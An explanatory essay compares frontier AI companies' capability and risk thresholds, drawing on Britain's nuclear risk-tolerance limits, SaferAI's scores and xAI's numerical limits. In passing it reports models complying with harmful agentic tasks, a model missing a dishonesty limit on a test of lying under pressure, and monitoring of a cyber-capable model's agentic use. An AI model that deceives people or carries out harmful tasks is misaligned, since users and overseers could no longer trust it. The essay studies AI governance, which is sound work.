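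Thresholds can also be too strict. If any detectable improvement counted as intolerable, developers would have a reason not to test thoroughly. A small improvement should instead prompt more tests and more work on safeguards. Even a sensible margin would delay some models that would have turned out to be harmless and useful.

Raman and colleagues at Berkeley argue that setting thresholds "cannot be left to industry actors alone". Under their proposal for harms that build up across society, researchers and civil society would study how severe the harms are, governments would set the level that society will accept, and developers would show that their models stay below it. Governments would need enough expertise of their own to check what developers told them. The team also cites a 2024 survey of AI experts by Uuk and colleagues, in which between 51 and 78 per cent agreed that third parties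 should set such thresholds.

The team left open the hardest choice, which was how much risk to accept. Its sample risk thresholds use placeholders such as "x%", and it expected wide consultation to supply the numbers. Consultation would bring in people a company might never think to ask, but it does not settle what to do when they disagree. Jackson and colleagues report a similar worry from their workshop, where participants thought wider involvement could make a decision more legitimate, but also harder to reach and easier for interested parties to influence.

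### How Britain set limits for nuclear power

Britain faced a version of this problem in the 1980s. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a long public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's workplace safety regulator, publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. Until then, people had tended to leave such questions to experts. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 after public comments and another inquiry.

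The HSE wrote that the final judgement about a risk belonged to the people who had to bear it, not to experts alone. It called a risk "tolerable" if people would live with it for some benefit, as long as they were confident that someone was controlling it and would reduce it further where possible. The revised version gives several yearly limits and benchmarks.

| Yearly risk of death | What the HSE used it for | A comparable risk |
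|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that a large group of workers should face for much of their working lives | Work in the most dangerous jobs in industries such as mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should face from a large industrial plant | Dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | A benchmark for new nuclear power stations | Dying in an accident at work in the safest parts of industry |
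| 1 in a million | A level so low that further spending on safety would not be reasonable | Electrocution at home |

These figures were based on risks people already accepted. One in 1,000 was about the highest risk any large group of British workers normally faced, although fishermen and some smaller groups, such as divers, faced more. The HSE thought the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower. The benchmark for new nuclear stations came from the second inquiry, at Hinkley Point, whose inspector had wanted a stricter limit.

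The limit for large accidents has a more political history. Parliament discussed the danger from industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and ministers decided that after improvements it was just tolerable. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) used that judgement to propose a wider rule that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major site is intolerable if it is estimated at more than one in 5,000 a year. The Seoul commitments also use the word "intolerable", though this may be a coincidence.

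HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* describes an arrangement in which companies must demonstrate that they have reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and the regulator's staff judge whether they have succeeded. In nuclear power, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), inspectors assess the operator's safety case, its written argument that the plant is safe. Koessler and colleagues have a similar arrangement in mind for AI.

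The comparison also weakens the argument that governments had to wait for better measurements. The HSE published limits even though it admitted that its figures were "unavoidably broad estimates". In 1988 it calculated the yearly chance of an uncontrolled release of radioactivity at about one in a million, then treated the true figure as up to ten times higher to allow for human error and other things it could not calculate.

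For many hazardous chemicals, the HSE had too little data to estimate how likely a given exposure was to make a worker ill, so it limited the exposure itself. These limits, which the state chose, work much like capability thresholds because they are measurable substitutes for a risk that nobody can calculate.

British safety regulation, though, relied more on established good practice than on numerical limits. In 2001 the HSE remarked that its limits on individual risk "rarely bite", because most industries keep risks well below them and because public concern often matters more. It usually starts by expecting companies to follow established good practice, whatever the risk estimates are. AI developers had little established practice to follow in 2024, so a government that copied only the limits would have left out the most important part of the British approach.

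AI differs from nuclear power in other ways that make a limit harder to set and apply. The HSE could compare the risk from a reactor with the risks of mining and driving because it had years of statistics on deaths in mines and on roads. It was also concerned mainly with accidents, whereas many of the worst risks from AI involve people who mean to cause harm and will change their methods when a safeguard stops them. A power station also stays in one place, so an inspector can work out who lives near it, while a model's users and victims may be anywhere.

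The HSE noted that an accident at some French reactors could affect southern Britain, but it could not include those reactors in its calculations, and it concluded that Britain in effect accepted the risk. Most countries are always in this position with AI, because the leading developers are based in only a few. A British limit on AI risk would not have directly governed the development of a model in California.

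A licensing system also backed the HSE's limits. Nobody could run a nuclear power station in Britain without the regulator's permission. The Seoul commitments gave no government a comparable power, so a government that had chosen a numerical threshold in May 2024 would still have needed the companies' consent, or a law of its own, to put it into effect.

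## How much do the companies' thresholds differ?

The companies mostly worried about the same few dangers, but they set their thresholds at different levels and measured them in different ways. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve signatories that had published safety frameworks by December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had none.

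The other eight signatories offered little to compare. Six had no framework on METR's list, IBM's document covered general AI governance, and Samsung's covered on-device AI.

Companies outside METR's nine may also have set thresholds, because the footnote in the Seoul commitments also allows thresholds based on safeguards or on how customers use a model. The nine are less international than the twenty signatories. Eight are American, and the ninth, G42, is Emirati. No company from China, South Korea, Canada or France had published a capability threshold.

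Six of the nine issued new documents in 2026. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) came out in February, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also dates from April, according to the website CalcSnippets. In May, OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with laws in California and the European Union, but the company still relies on its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) for the most serious risks. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. The new xAI document mentions "risk tiers" but describes none, which reduces METR's count from nine to eight.

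### The thresholds side by side

The table compares eight companies. The wording for Amazon and G42 comes from METR's comparison. Meta's row shows version 1.1 of its earlier *Frontier AI Framework* because that version's test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe is unlike any other company's. CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Company and date of text | Risks covered | Kind of threshold | Whose help counts, for biological risk | Baseline for comparison |
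|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, as of December 2025 | CBRN, cyberattacks, automated AI research | One capability for each risk | Anyone who is not an expert in the subject | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Capabilities, and for research also the pace of progress | People with basic technical backgrounds; for novel weapons, a well-resourced team | None stated for known weapons; for novel ones, the best AI models of 2023 |
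| G42, as of December 2025 | Biological threats, cyberattacks | One capability for each risk, loosely described | Someone with only introductory biology experience | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | Capabilities, mostly tied to expected harm | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI |
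| Meta, as of December 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks (loss of control added in 2026) | Contribution to a listed threat scenario | Groups ranging from low-skilled to expert | Whether the model "uniquely" enables the threat |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | CBRN, cyberattacks, autonomy; also loss of control and manipulation, without levels | Four capability levels | Low-skilled people, science graduates and PhD-level experts, at different levels | Currently available tools, including downloadable models |
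| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Two capability levels | Novices at the lower level, experts at the higher | Tools available in 2021, at the lower level |
| xAI, June 2026 | CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Tiers mentioned but not described | Not specified | None stated |

### Which dangers count

Biological weapons are the most widely shared concern. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison (all but Cohere's) name them. Ten name cyberattacks. Six treat the automation of AI research as a danger in its own right, because it could speed up AI development so much that other dangerous capabilities arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

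A company can name a danger without setting a threshold for it. In December 2025, Anthropic listed cyberattacks only as something to investigate, partly because the same skills might help defenders. xAI also had no cyber threshold and relied on training its models to refuse criminal requests, because the models had shown less hacking skill than a human professional in outside tests. Seven of the twelve companies had a cyber threshold.

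The companies also disagree about nuclear weapons. Amazon, Google and Microsoft cover them in the same threshold as biological weapons. OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats because, it says, a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge and materials that are very hard to get. Anthropic's current weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons.

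Manipulation is even harder to classify. OpenAI scored models on persuasion under its first framework, in 2023, but in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* it moved persuasion to its other rules, such as restrictions on political campaigning. Google has a manipulation threshold that it calls exploratory. Microsoft began tracking manipulation and loss of control in February 2026 but has set no levels for either, and says it is still researching how to do so. Its change log links the revision to the EU's code of practice and to new laws in New York and California, so Microsoft may have added these risks more because of regulation than because its view of the danger changed.

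Cohere and Nvidia included harms that are more everyday. Cohere's list has malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure computer code. Nvidia's includes large-scale unlawful discrimination alongside cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and the company rates a model by its capabilities, its intended use and how independently it operates. Some of these harms are far more common than AI-assisted terrorism, but a company can manage them carefully without ever stating when a severe risk would become intolerable, which was the focus of the Seoul commitments. METR found that neither company had set conditions for halting a release, although Nvidia had some for halting development.

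### What the thresholds measure

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open unprecedented ones. For cyberattacks, a model is High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI will not release a High model without adequate safeguards, and it requires them for a Critical model even during development.

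Google defines its critical capability levels by the harm that would result. For CBRN weapons, a model reaches the level when its "uplift" (how much it improves what someone can do) results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google therefore has to estimate the harm as well as test the model.

In April 2026 Google added an earlier threshold for CBRN help that could lead to "significant but not severe" harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed the earlier threshold but noted that Google had not explained how significant harm differs from severe harm. Without that distinction, a tester who knew exactly what a model could do might still not know which threshold it had crossed.

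Microsoft rates each model low, medium, high or critical, and releases it only if the rating is low or medium once safeguards are in place. It defines the autonomy levels partly by how long tasks take a person. A low-rated model can do software tasks that take less than an hour, while a high-rated one can do general tasks that take several days. Amazon sets a single threshold for each risk and publishes no lower levels that would show when a model is getting close to it.

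Until 2026, xAI used a different kind of measure, based on a model's refusals rather than its knowledge. Under its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a model was acceptable for release if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries in an internal set of biology and chemistry questions. This test would pass a highly capable model that refused nearly everything and fail a harmless one that tried to answer every question.

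The limit was precise but quite loose, since a model could answer 49 of 1,000 restricted questions and still pass. If each attempt had an independent 1-in-20 chance of success, someone who asked 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting an answer. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and the company had other safeguards. The questions were internal, so outsiders could not easily check the result. A second limit required a model's dishonesty rate to stay below 50% on a public test of whether models lie under pressure.

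xAI's 2026 framework omits both numbers. Instead, xAI promises to review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before accepting a risk. That sentence and the one before it in xAI's framework match OpenAI's framework from the previous month word for word, but only OpenAI's framework sets out the tiers.

Magic, a small developer of coding models, also used numbers. One of its warning signs for cyberattacks was a model that cut an expert's cost of finding an unknown software flaw, or of breaking critical infrastructure, at least tenfold. Another was a model that gave a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing power "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Magic specified the student's budget but not how likely success had to be.

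### Whose help counts

The companies use different labels for people with similar skills. OpenAI uses "novice" for anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which would include someone with a biology degree and no specialist training. Microsoft would call the same person "medium-skilled" and reserve "low-skilled" for people who know less. A reader who compared only the labels might think OpenAI's threshold was about much less capable people than Microsoft's.

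The difference matters because a beginner needs more help than a graduate, and may not understand an explanation that a graduate could use. A model may therefore need to be more capable to cross G42's threshold, which refers to a person with only introductory biology experience, than to cross OpenAI's. A model that crossed G42's threshold would also be more dangerous, since far more people have taken an introductory course than have a relevant degree. Microsoft likewise rates a model high-risk if it gives science graduates meaningful help with a known threat, and critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for low-skilled people.

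Google DeepMind classifies attackers by their resources instead of their education. Microsoft treats a wealthy group with no scientists differently from a lone expert with no money, while Google looks at how much each can spend and organise. Neither approach is obviously better. Money can buy expertise, although a group building a weapon would have trouble recruiting openly.

Few of the thresholds deal with states. Anthropic's policy in December 2025 included a threshold for models that substantially helped a moderately resourced state weapons programme. The 2026 version describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. A model would cross the threshold if it could replace a specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit from perhaps a few hundred people in the world. Meta took both state and non-state attackers into account, but its published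 scenarios distinguish groups by skill and resources.

### Compared with what?

Whether a new model counts as a large help with a dangerous project depends on which baseline the company uses. Suppose a project would take a science graduate 100 weeks with the tools of 2021, 40 weeks with AI models that anyone can download today, and 35 weeks with the company's new model. The new model saves 65 weeks compared with the 2021 tools but only five compared with the models already available.

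OpenAI measures High biological capability against the tools available in 2021, Google uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, and Anthropic compares against the best models of 2023 for novel weapons. All three baselines are fixed, so a model can't look safer just because its rivals have become more dangerous. Microsoft's baseline changes over time because it considers how much a model adds to the tools and information available at the time, including models with downloadable weights. Amazon's threshold also refers to other publicly available research or tools, which could well include a rival's model.

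A good argument for a moving baseline is that if the same help is already free online, withholding a new model deprives users of its benefits and protects almost nobody. But as with any test of marginal risk, small increases can add up without any one of them crossing a threshold.

Meta's word "uniquely" seems to go further than either approach. On its ordinary meaning, a model could save an attacker years of work and still not "uniquely enable" the attack if another route existed. Meta applied this test only to its top threshold, critical risk, and defined high and moderate risk by how much the model helped. For some cyberattacks, it also compared the cost of using the model with the black-market price of similar services. That price is a practical measure, but if AI made crime cheaper for everyone, the price would fall and the threshold would become harder to cross.

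Google DeepMind uses a fixed baseline to determine whether a model has reached a threshold, but a moving baseline can still affect its final decision. When the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. If a rival has released a similar model with weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that its own adds little risk, even after recording that the model is dangerous.

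### Automated AI research

The thresholds for AI research are easier to compare, because several companies have written down a speed or a price.

Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical capability is met if a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. A doubling in speed could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of this OpenAI test. OpenAI also has another test, based on the model's own skill.

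The companies' thresholds differ just as much on cost. Google's higher level requires a model to automate the work of any of its AI research teams at roughly the same cost, and Microsoft's critical level requires full automation at "a fraction of human labor costs". An AI workforce that did everything at three times the cost of the human staff would cross Anthropic's threshold but neither of these. It might be about as dangerous as a cheaper one, since a company in a hurry could decide that the extra speed was worth the money.

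Amazon's threshold requires the most automation. The model must replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks. A model that automated nearly all of a company's research would still fall below the threshold if people remained in charge of deployment.

### One model under eight frameworks

Suppose a developer tests a new model before adding safeguards. In the tests, the model gives people with a basic science degree meaningful help towards making and using a known biological weapon, more than any other public tool could. Most of them would still fail. The model gives experts little help and could not carry out the work by itself.

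| Framework | Has the model crossed a threshold? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes, High | OpenAI does not release the model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and it protects the model during development |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Yes, high | Microsoft adds safeguards and tests again; the rating must fall to medium or low before release |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Yes, if the weapon could do catastrophic damage | Anthropic applies at least its level 3 protections, including filters that screen for dangerous requests and controls against theft |
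| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Yes, if it expects severe harm; if only significant harm, the earlier threshold | Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards; severe harm also requires a written safety case |
| Meta, version 1.1 | Probably not critical, but perhaps high or moderate | Meta stops development only if a model is critical and it cannot reduce the risk |
| Amazon, 2025 | No, because people could not "reliably" succeed | The threshold triggers nothing; a model that crossed it would need appropriate safeguards |
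| G42, 2025 | Unclear, because the test did not include beginners | If a beginner could succeed, G42 would substantially strengthen its safeguards |
| xAI, 2026 | Impossible to tell | xAI makes an overall judgement about whether the risk is acceptable |

OpenAI and Microsoft give the clearest answers because each describes almost exactly this situation, though somebody still has to decide what counts as "meaningful" help. OpenAI's wording also requires that the help "enables" novices to create the threat, and a company could argue that it doesn't if most novices fail. That argument is less likely because OpenAI has said it has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed when it could not rule out that it had been.

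Amazon's threshold is the easiest to stay below. A model crosses it only by enabling a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. A model that raised the chance of success from one in 1,000 to one in ten could therefore stay below the threshold, even though some attackers might accept those odds.

Under xAI's 2025 framework, the company would have checked how often the finished model answered restricted questions and released it if the figure was below 1 in 20. The test of what science graduates could do would not have affected the decision.

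Now suppose the model is the same, but a rival had published one with the same abilities a month earlier, for anyone to download. OpenAI's verdict would not change, because it compares the model with a 2021 baseline. Google's threshold would not change either, but Google could more easily accept the remaining risk. Microsoft might give the model a lower rating. Under Meta's old test, the new model would no longer be the only source of the help.

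If the model has crossed a threshold, the company usually releases it with safeguards. Companies also use similar safeguards: refusals, filters, monitoring and better protection of the weights. A company with a looser threshold may well use some of them even if the model hasn't crossed it. For a model like this one, the wording of the threshold probably matters less than how well the safeguards work, which each company judges for itself.

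### What happens at the highest levels

The consequences differ more for the most capable models. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all agentic use of the model for risky actions.

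Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It attributed the slowdown both to Astra's capabilities and to a separate incident in which its systems were involved in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, so the threshold may not have been the only cause.

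Other frameworks would not necessarily have led to the same steps. Google DeepMind has only one level for cyberattacks. For models that reach it, the company requires safeguards against misuse for external releases but not for further development. It recommends protecting these models' weights against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It thinks the benefits of stronger security would probably not justify the harm to innovation, because defenders can use AI too and society can adapt. Microsoft would apply its tightest security to a model it rated critical, and would pause development if it could not reduce the risk sufficiently. METR found no conditions for halting development in Amazon's framework, or in xAI's at the time.

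### Products, threats or caution?

The thresholds differ partly because the companies have different products and customers. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, which have good reason to worry about insecure code and illegal discrimination. Magic builds coding models, so its detailed cyber thresholds make sense. G42 plans safeguards for biological design tools, a specialised kind of model that many developers do not make.

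But product differences can't explain most of the differences among the thresholds of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all offer general-purpose models to the public and to businesses. Some reflect disagreements about the threat. Google thinks defenders can adapt to AI-assisted hacking. OpenAI considers physical materials and secrecy a strong barrier to nuclear weapons. Reasonable experts could hold either view, and a company that takes a danger less seriously for such reasons isn't necessarily less careful.

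Comparing Amazon and Microsoft is a better test of caution because their CBRN thresholds are similar. Both concern people without specialist training and compare the model with other available tools. But Microsoft's threshold is met when the model gives a science graduate "meaningful uplift", while Amazon's is met only when a non-expert can reliably succeed. No difference in their products or in the threat obviously justifies this gap. As written, Microsoft's threshold is more cautious, although Amazon's staff may apply safeguards earlier than theirs requires.

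Some differences may also be accidents of drafting. Companies borrow wording from one another. The xAI and OpenAI documents contain matching sentences, Microsoft's description of high-risk hacking shares several phrases with Anthropic's older description of cyber operations, and Magic and Anthropic both wrote of a "dramatic acceleration" in the rate at which AI systems scale up. Borrowing is a sensible way to spread good ideas, but it means a carefully worded threshold is not always evidence of a company's own analysis.

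Competition limits how cautious the companies will promise to be. For their most dangerous future models, both Anthropic and Google have described stronger protections than they are willing to commit to alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now separates the protections it will adopt whatever its rivals do from those it only recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Google recommends exceptional security for a model that could automate its AI research, but stresses that the whole field would have to adopt it.

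## Do the thresholds say how much risk is too much?

The thresholds mostly do not define how much risk is too much. A capability threshold sets when a company should add safeguards but not how much risk may remain afterwards, so two companies could adopt identically worded thresholds and accept very different amounts of risk.

### One extra attack a century

The figures in this example are invented. Ten groups a year attempt a certain kind of biological attack, and without AI each has a 1% chance of success. A new model would raise that chance to 3%, so the average number of successful attacks would rise by 0.2 a year, from 0.1 to 0.3. The developer builds safeguards that stop 95% of the added successes, which leaves 0.01 added successful attacks a year, or about one a century.

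Someone now has to decide whether that is intolerable. More tests of the model will not settle the question, because the answer depends on the developer's risk tolerance.

| The most the developer will accept | Verdict on one added attack in 100 years | Share of added successes the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| One added attack in 20 years | Tolerable | 75% |
| One in 100 years | Exactly at the limit | 95% |
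| One in 1,000 years | Ten times too high | 99.5% |
| One in 10,000 years | 100 times too high | 99.95% |

The model has the same abilities in every row, so a capability threshold set at a 3% chance of success would trigger safeguards in all four cases. Judging when those safeguards are good enough requires the tolerance.

The number of deaths per attack matters too. One attack a century means an average of 0.2 deaths a year if a typical attack kills 20 people, but 10,000 a year if it kills a million.

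In established risk management, organisations typically use an explicit method to decide how much risk is tolerable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with AI companies' reliance on capability thresholds. Risk thresholds can be qualitative. Koessler and colleagues mention rules such as proceeding only if the risk seems low, though these appear to be very uncommon in regulation. They also cite an early but very vague risk threshold from Google, which said in 2018 that it would go ahead with a risky application only if it believed that "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks".

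### SaferAI's scores

The most detailed check on what companies have written is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first posted in December 2025 by SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. It covers the twelve Seoul signatories that had published safety frameworks. SaferAI scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria and published its reasons for every score.

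The criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They fall into four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and decides what is acceptable, how it reduces them, and how it governs itself. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the matter, and 100% means it could hardly be better. A promise that a company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" it.

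Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%. A framework that combined the companies' best passages on each criterion would score 54%.

The scores for risk tolerance were lower still. SaferAI looked for the most risk a company would accept, ideally stated as the probability of a given amount of harm, such as a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the other nine companies all scored below 10%. A company that combined the best passages from all twelve would still score only 23%.

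SaferAI gives four-fifths of the marks in this score for defining a risk tolerance and one-fifth for the process of choosing it. Within the definition, a third of the marks are for describing the unacceptable harm and the rest are for attaching probabilities to it. A company that described the harm perfectly and did nothing else would therefore score about 27%, which is close to Meta's 22%. The scores are low mainly because nearly every company left out the probabilities.

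### Harm without a likelihood

Several companies did describe the harm. The table shows the three that scored highest on tolerance, with Google DeepMind for contrast. It uses the versions of their frameworks that SaferAI scored.

| Company | The harm it wants to prevent | The highest likelihood it would accept | Score for tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Listed outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams | Not stated | 22% |
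| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not stated | 16% |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | A "non-trivial" risk is too much, with no definition of "non-trivial" | 13% |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", with no definition | A "heightened" risk, with no definition | 4% |

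Of these companies, OpenAI and xAI came closest to giving a number, but their definitions differ widely. An attack that killed 500 people would be catastrophic by xAI's definition but might not count as severe by OpenAI's, and OpenAI's figure for economic damage is more than 100 times higher than xAI's.

xAI's lower figure for severe harm doesn't show that it was the more cautious of the two, because caution also depends on how likely a company allows the harm to be. A company that accepted a one-in-ten chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people would be accepting an average of ten deaths a year. If another company accepted a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 5,000, the average would be half a death a year, making it 20 times stricter despite its higher figure for severe harm.

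xAI's definition applied only to the misuse of its models. It set no figure for harm from a model that escaped human control, although it named loss of control as one of its two main risks. In December 2025 xAI replaced its own figures with those in a new Californian law, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" of such an incident, so the likelihood is still a matter of interpretation. In its June 2026 framework, xAI promises to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but its account of how it decides whether a risk is acceptable contains no figure for either.

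Two companies with very low scores on tolerance did use likelihood, but to prioritize risks. Nvidia multiplies a risk's likelihood by its severity and by a measure of how observable it is, and Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high. These are sensible ways to decide which risks to work on first, but a ranking doesn't show whether any of the risks is unacceptable. SaferAI found that neither company had set a maximum that combined likelihood and severity.

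Companies also wrote almost nothing about whom they had consulted on their risk tolerance. Eleven of the twelve scored zero on whether they had consulted the public or sought guidance from regulators. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning outside research and information from industry forums. A company may still have taken advice on a capability threshold without discussing how much risk was acceptable, so the low scores do not prove that the companies set their thresholds alone. xAI, for instance, credited the biosecurity group SecureBio with helping to develop the questions for its biology and chemistry test, but did not say who had chosen the pass mark.

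When a company has not stated how much risk it will tolerate, whoever is in charge when a model is ready makes that decision. OpenAI's framework, for example, explicitly makes the company's leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks".

### Is a number too much to ask?

The companies can reasonably argue that nobody else has produced a good number for the risk that worries them most. In 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common thresholds for misuse from expected harm, the likelihood of each outcome multiplied by its severity. Their method is to model a set of attacks, separate the harm that would happen anyway from the harm AI adds, and use test results to estimate the AI's share. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a number.

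In the invented example, researchers would need a trial with roughly 770 people in each of two groups to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the rise in success from 1% to 3%. The trial would still not measure how many people in the world are attempting an attack, or how well the safeguards would stop them.

These difficulties make risk hard to estimate, but a company can decide how much risk it would accept without an estimate. For example, it could publish a limit of at most one attack added by its model in 1,000 years, and admit that it can't yet tell whether it is meeting that limit.

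Few companies would want to publish a figure for how much risk is too much. It would look like permission for a certain number of deaths, and SaferAI accepts that detailed commitments may expose companies to legal liability. But people outside the company could argue about whether the figure was too high, and they would notice if it rose.

### xAI's 1-in-20 limit

SaferAI also looked for measurable thresholds for safeguards, such as a rule that a model must refuse more than 99% of harmful requests. It reported that no company had set one for the safeguards on a released model. This is surprising because the August version of xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which SaferAI scored, already required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, a refusal rate above 95%.

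SaferAI separates measures of how dangerous a model is from measures of how well its safeguards work. In its detailed notes on xAI, it counted the 1-in-20 limit as a measure of danger, with a ban on release as the consequence. It gave xAI 10% for numerical measures of danger and nothing for numerical safeguard thresholds.

This classification is defensible but strained. How often a model answers forbidden questions depends heavily on its safeguards, but SaferAI writes elsewhere in the notes that the limit seems to serve both purposes. It would be more accurate to say that one company set a measurable limit without showing that it was the right one. The correction would barely change the results, because this criterion makes up less than 1% of the overall score. Full marks on it would raise xAI's score from 16% to about 17%.

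The limit wouldn't count as a risk tolerance under either heading, because it has no stated connection to harm. A limit of 1 in 20 might be needlessly strict if a typical answer gave an attacker almost no help, but even 1 in 2,000 might be too lenient if a single answer could supply the missing step in making a weapon.

### How far to trust the scores

SaferAI scored companies' documents, which can make a company look better or worse than it is. A careful company would score badly if its framework were short, and a careless one might score well with a long framework until someone compared its promises with its conduct. SaferAI gives the example of xAI, which promised to share the results of its safety tests but then released its Grok 4 model without a report on them.

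The scores are also weak evidence of whether a threshold is in the right place. A company could define a dangerous capability precisely, set the threshold far too high, and still score well.

SaferAI describes its criteria as aspirational. AI companies have had a few years to develop practices that took other industries decades, so low totals were likely. Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that it controls a third of the risk. The rankings also depend on the method. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI disclosed that it helped to write G42's framework. G42 came third overall but scored only 7% on tolerance, so any favouritism did not extend to that part of the study.

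Many of the scores are out of date because five of the companies replaced their frameworks in 2026. OpenAI's 16% for tolerance is one of the more current figures. A newer assessment by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Mistral failing grades, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The assessment covers much more than safety frameworks, so its grades can't show whether any company has since adopted a risk tolerance.

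It is partly fair to object that SaferAI marked AI companies down for not behaving like nuclear operators. But the Midas Project reached a similar view of the thresholds in February 2025, when it graded companies on what they had promised in Seoul. It found that ten companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not kept every part of the promise.

The watchdog credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with specifically addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own or deceive people. But it considered even their thresholds "vague and non-comprehensive".

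The Midas Project's grades are even older than SaferAI's scores and predate OpenAI's current framework. Both organisations want companies to promise more, so neither is neutral. Still, they found much the same weakness using different standards.

### Can anyone tell when a company has crossed its threshold?

The footnote on thresholds in the UK government's text of the Seoul commitments requires that it "should be possible to assess" whether a company has breached its thresholds.

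xAI's two numerical limits, on restricted answers and on dishonesty, should have passed this test easily. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, quotes what xAI wrote about the honesty results of Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers. The company saw no serious concern, because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The dishonesty limit had no exception for programming models. xAI's explanation suggests that the model had missed it, and that the company had decided this did not matter.

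This reflects poorly on the company, but the threshold worked fairly well in that an outsider could compare the published rule with the published explanation and see that they did not match. The other limit was harder to check because, according to the same critique, xAI did not report whether the model had answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions.

A numerical limit may not be enough, because a model can meet it on one test and exceed it on another. While the 1-in-20 limit was still in force, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reported that the model complied with almost none of a set of harmful requests in ordinary chat, and with at most 2% when users tried to trick it. Both rates are well within the limit. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks with software tools, it complied 30% of the time, which is six times the limit.

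The 30% result on AgentHarm probably did not breach xAI's limit, because the limit applied to xAI's own questions on biology and chemistry, while AgentHarm covers many harms besides biological and chemical weapons. But the framework did not specify whether the limit covered attempts to trick the model.

xAI also left itself room to release a model that did badly. In a passage of the August 2025 framework that SaferAI quotes, the company wrote that the expected benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks that a particular test had identified. A reader who knew that a model had failed would therefore still not know whether xAI considered the risk intolerable.

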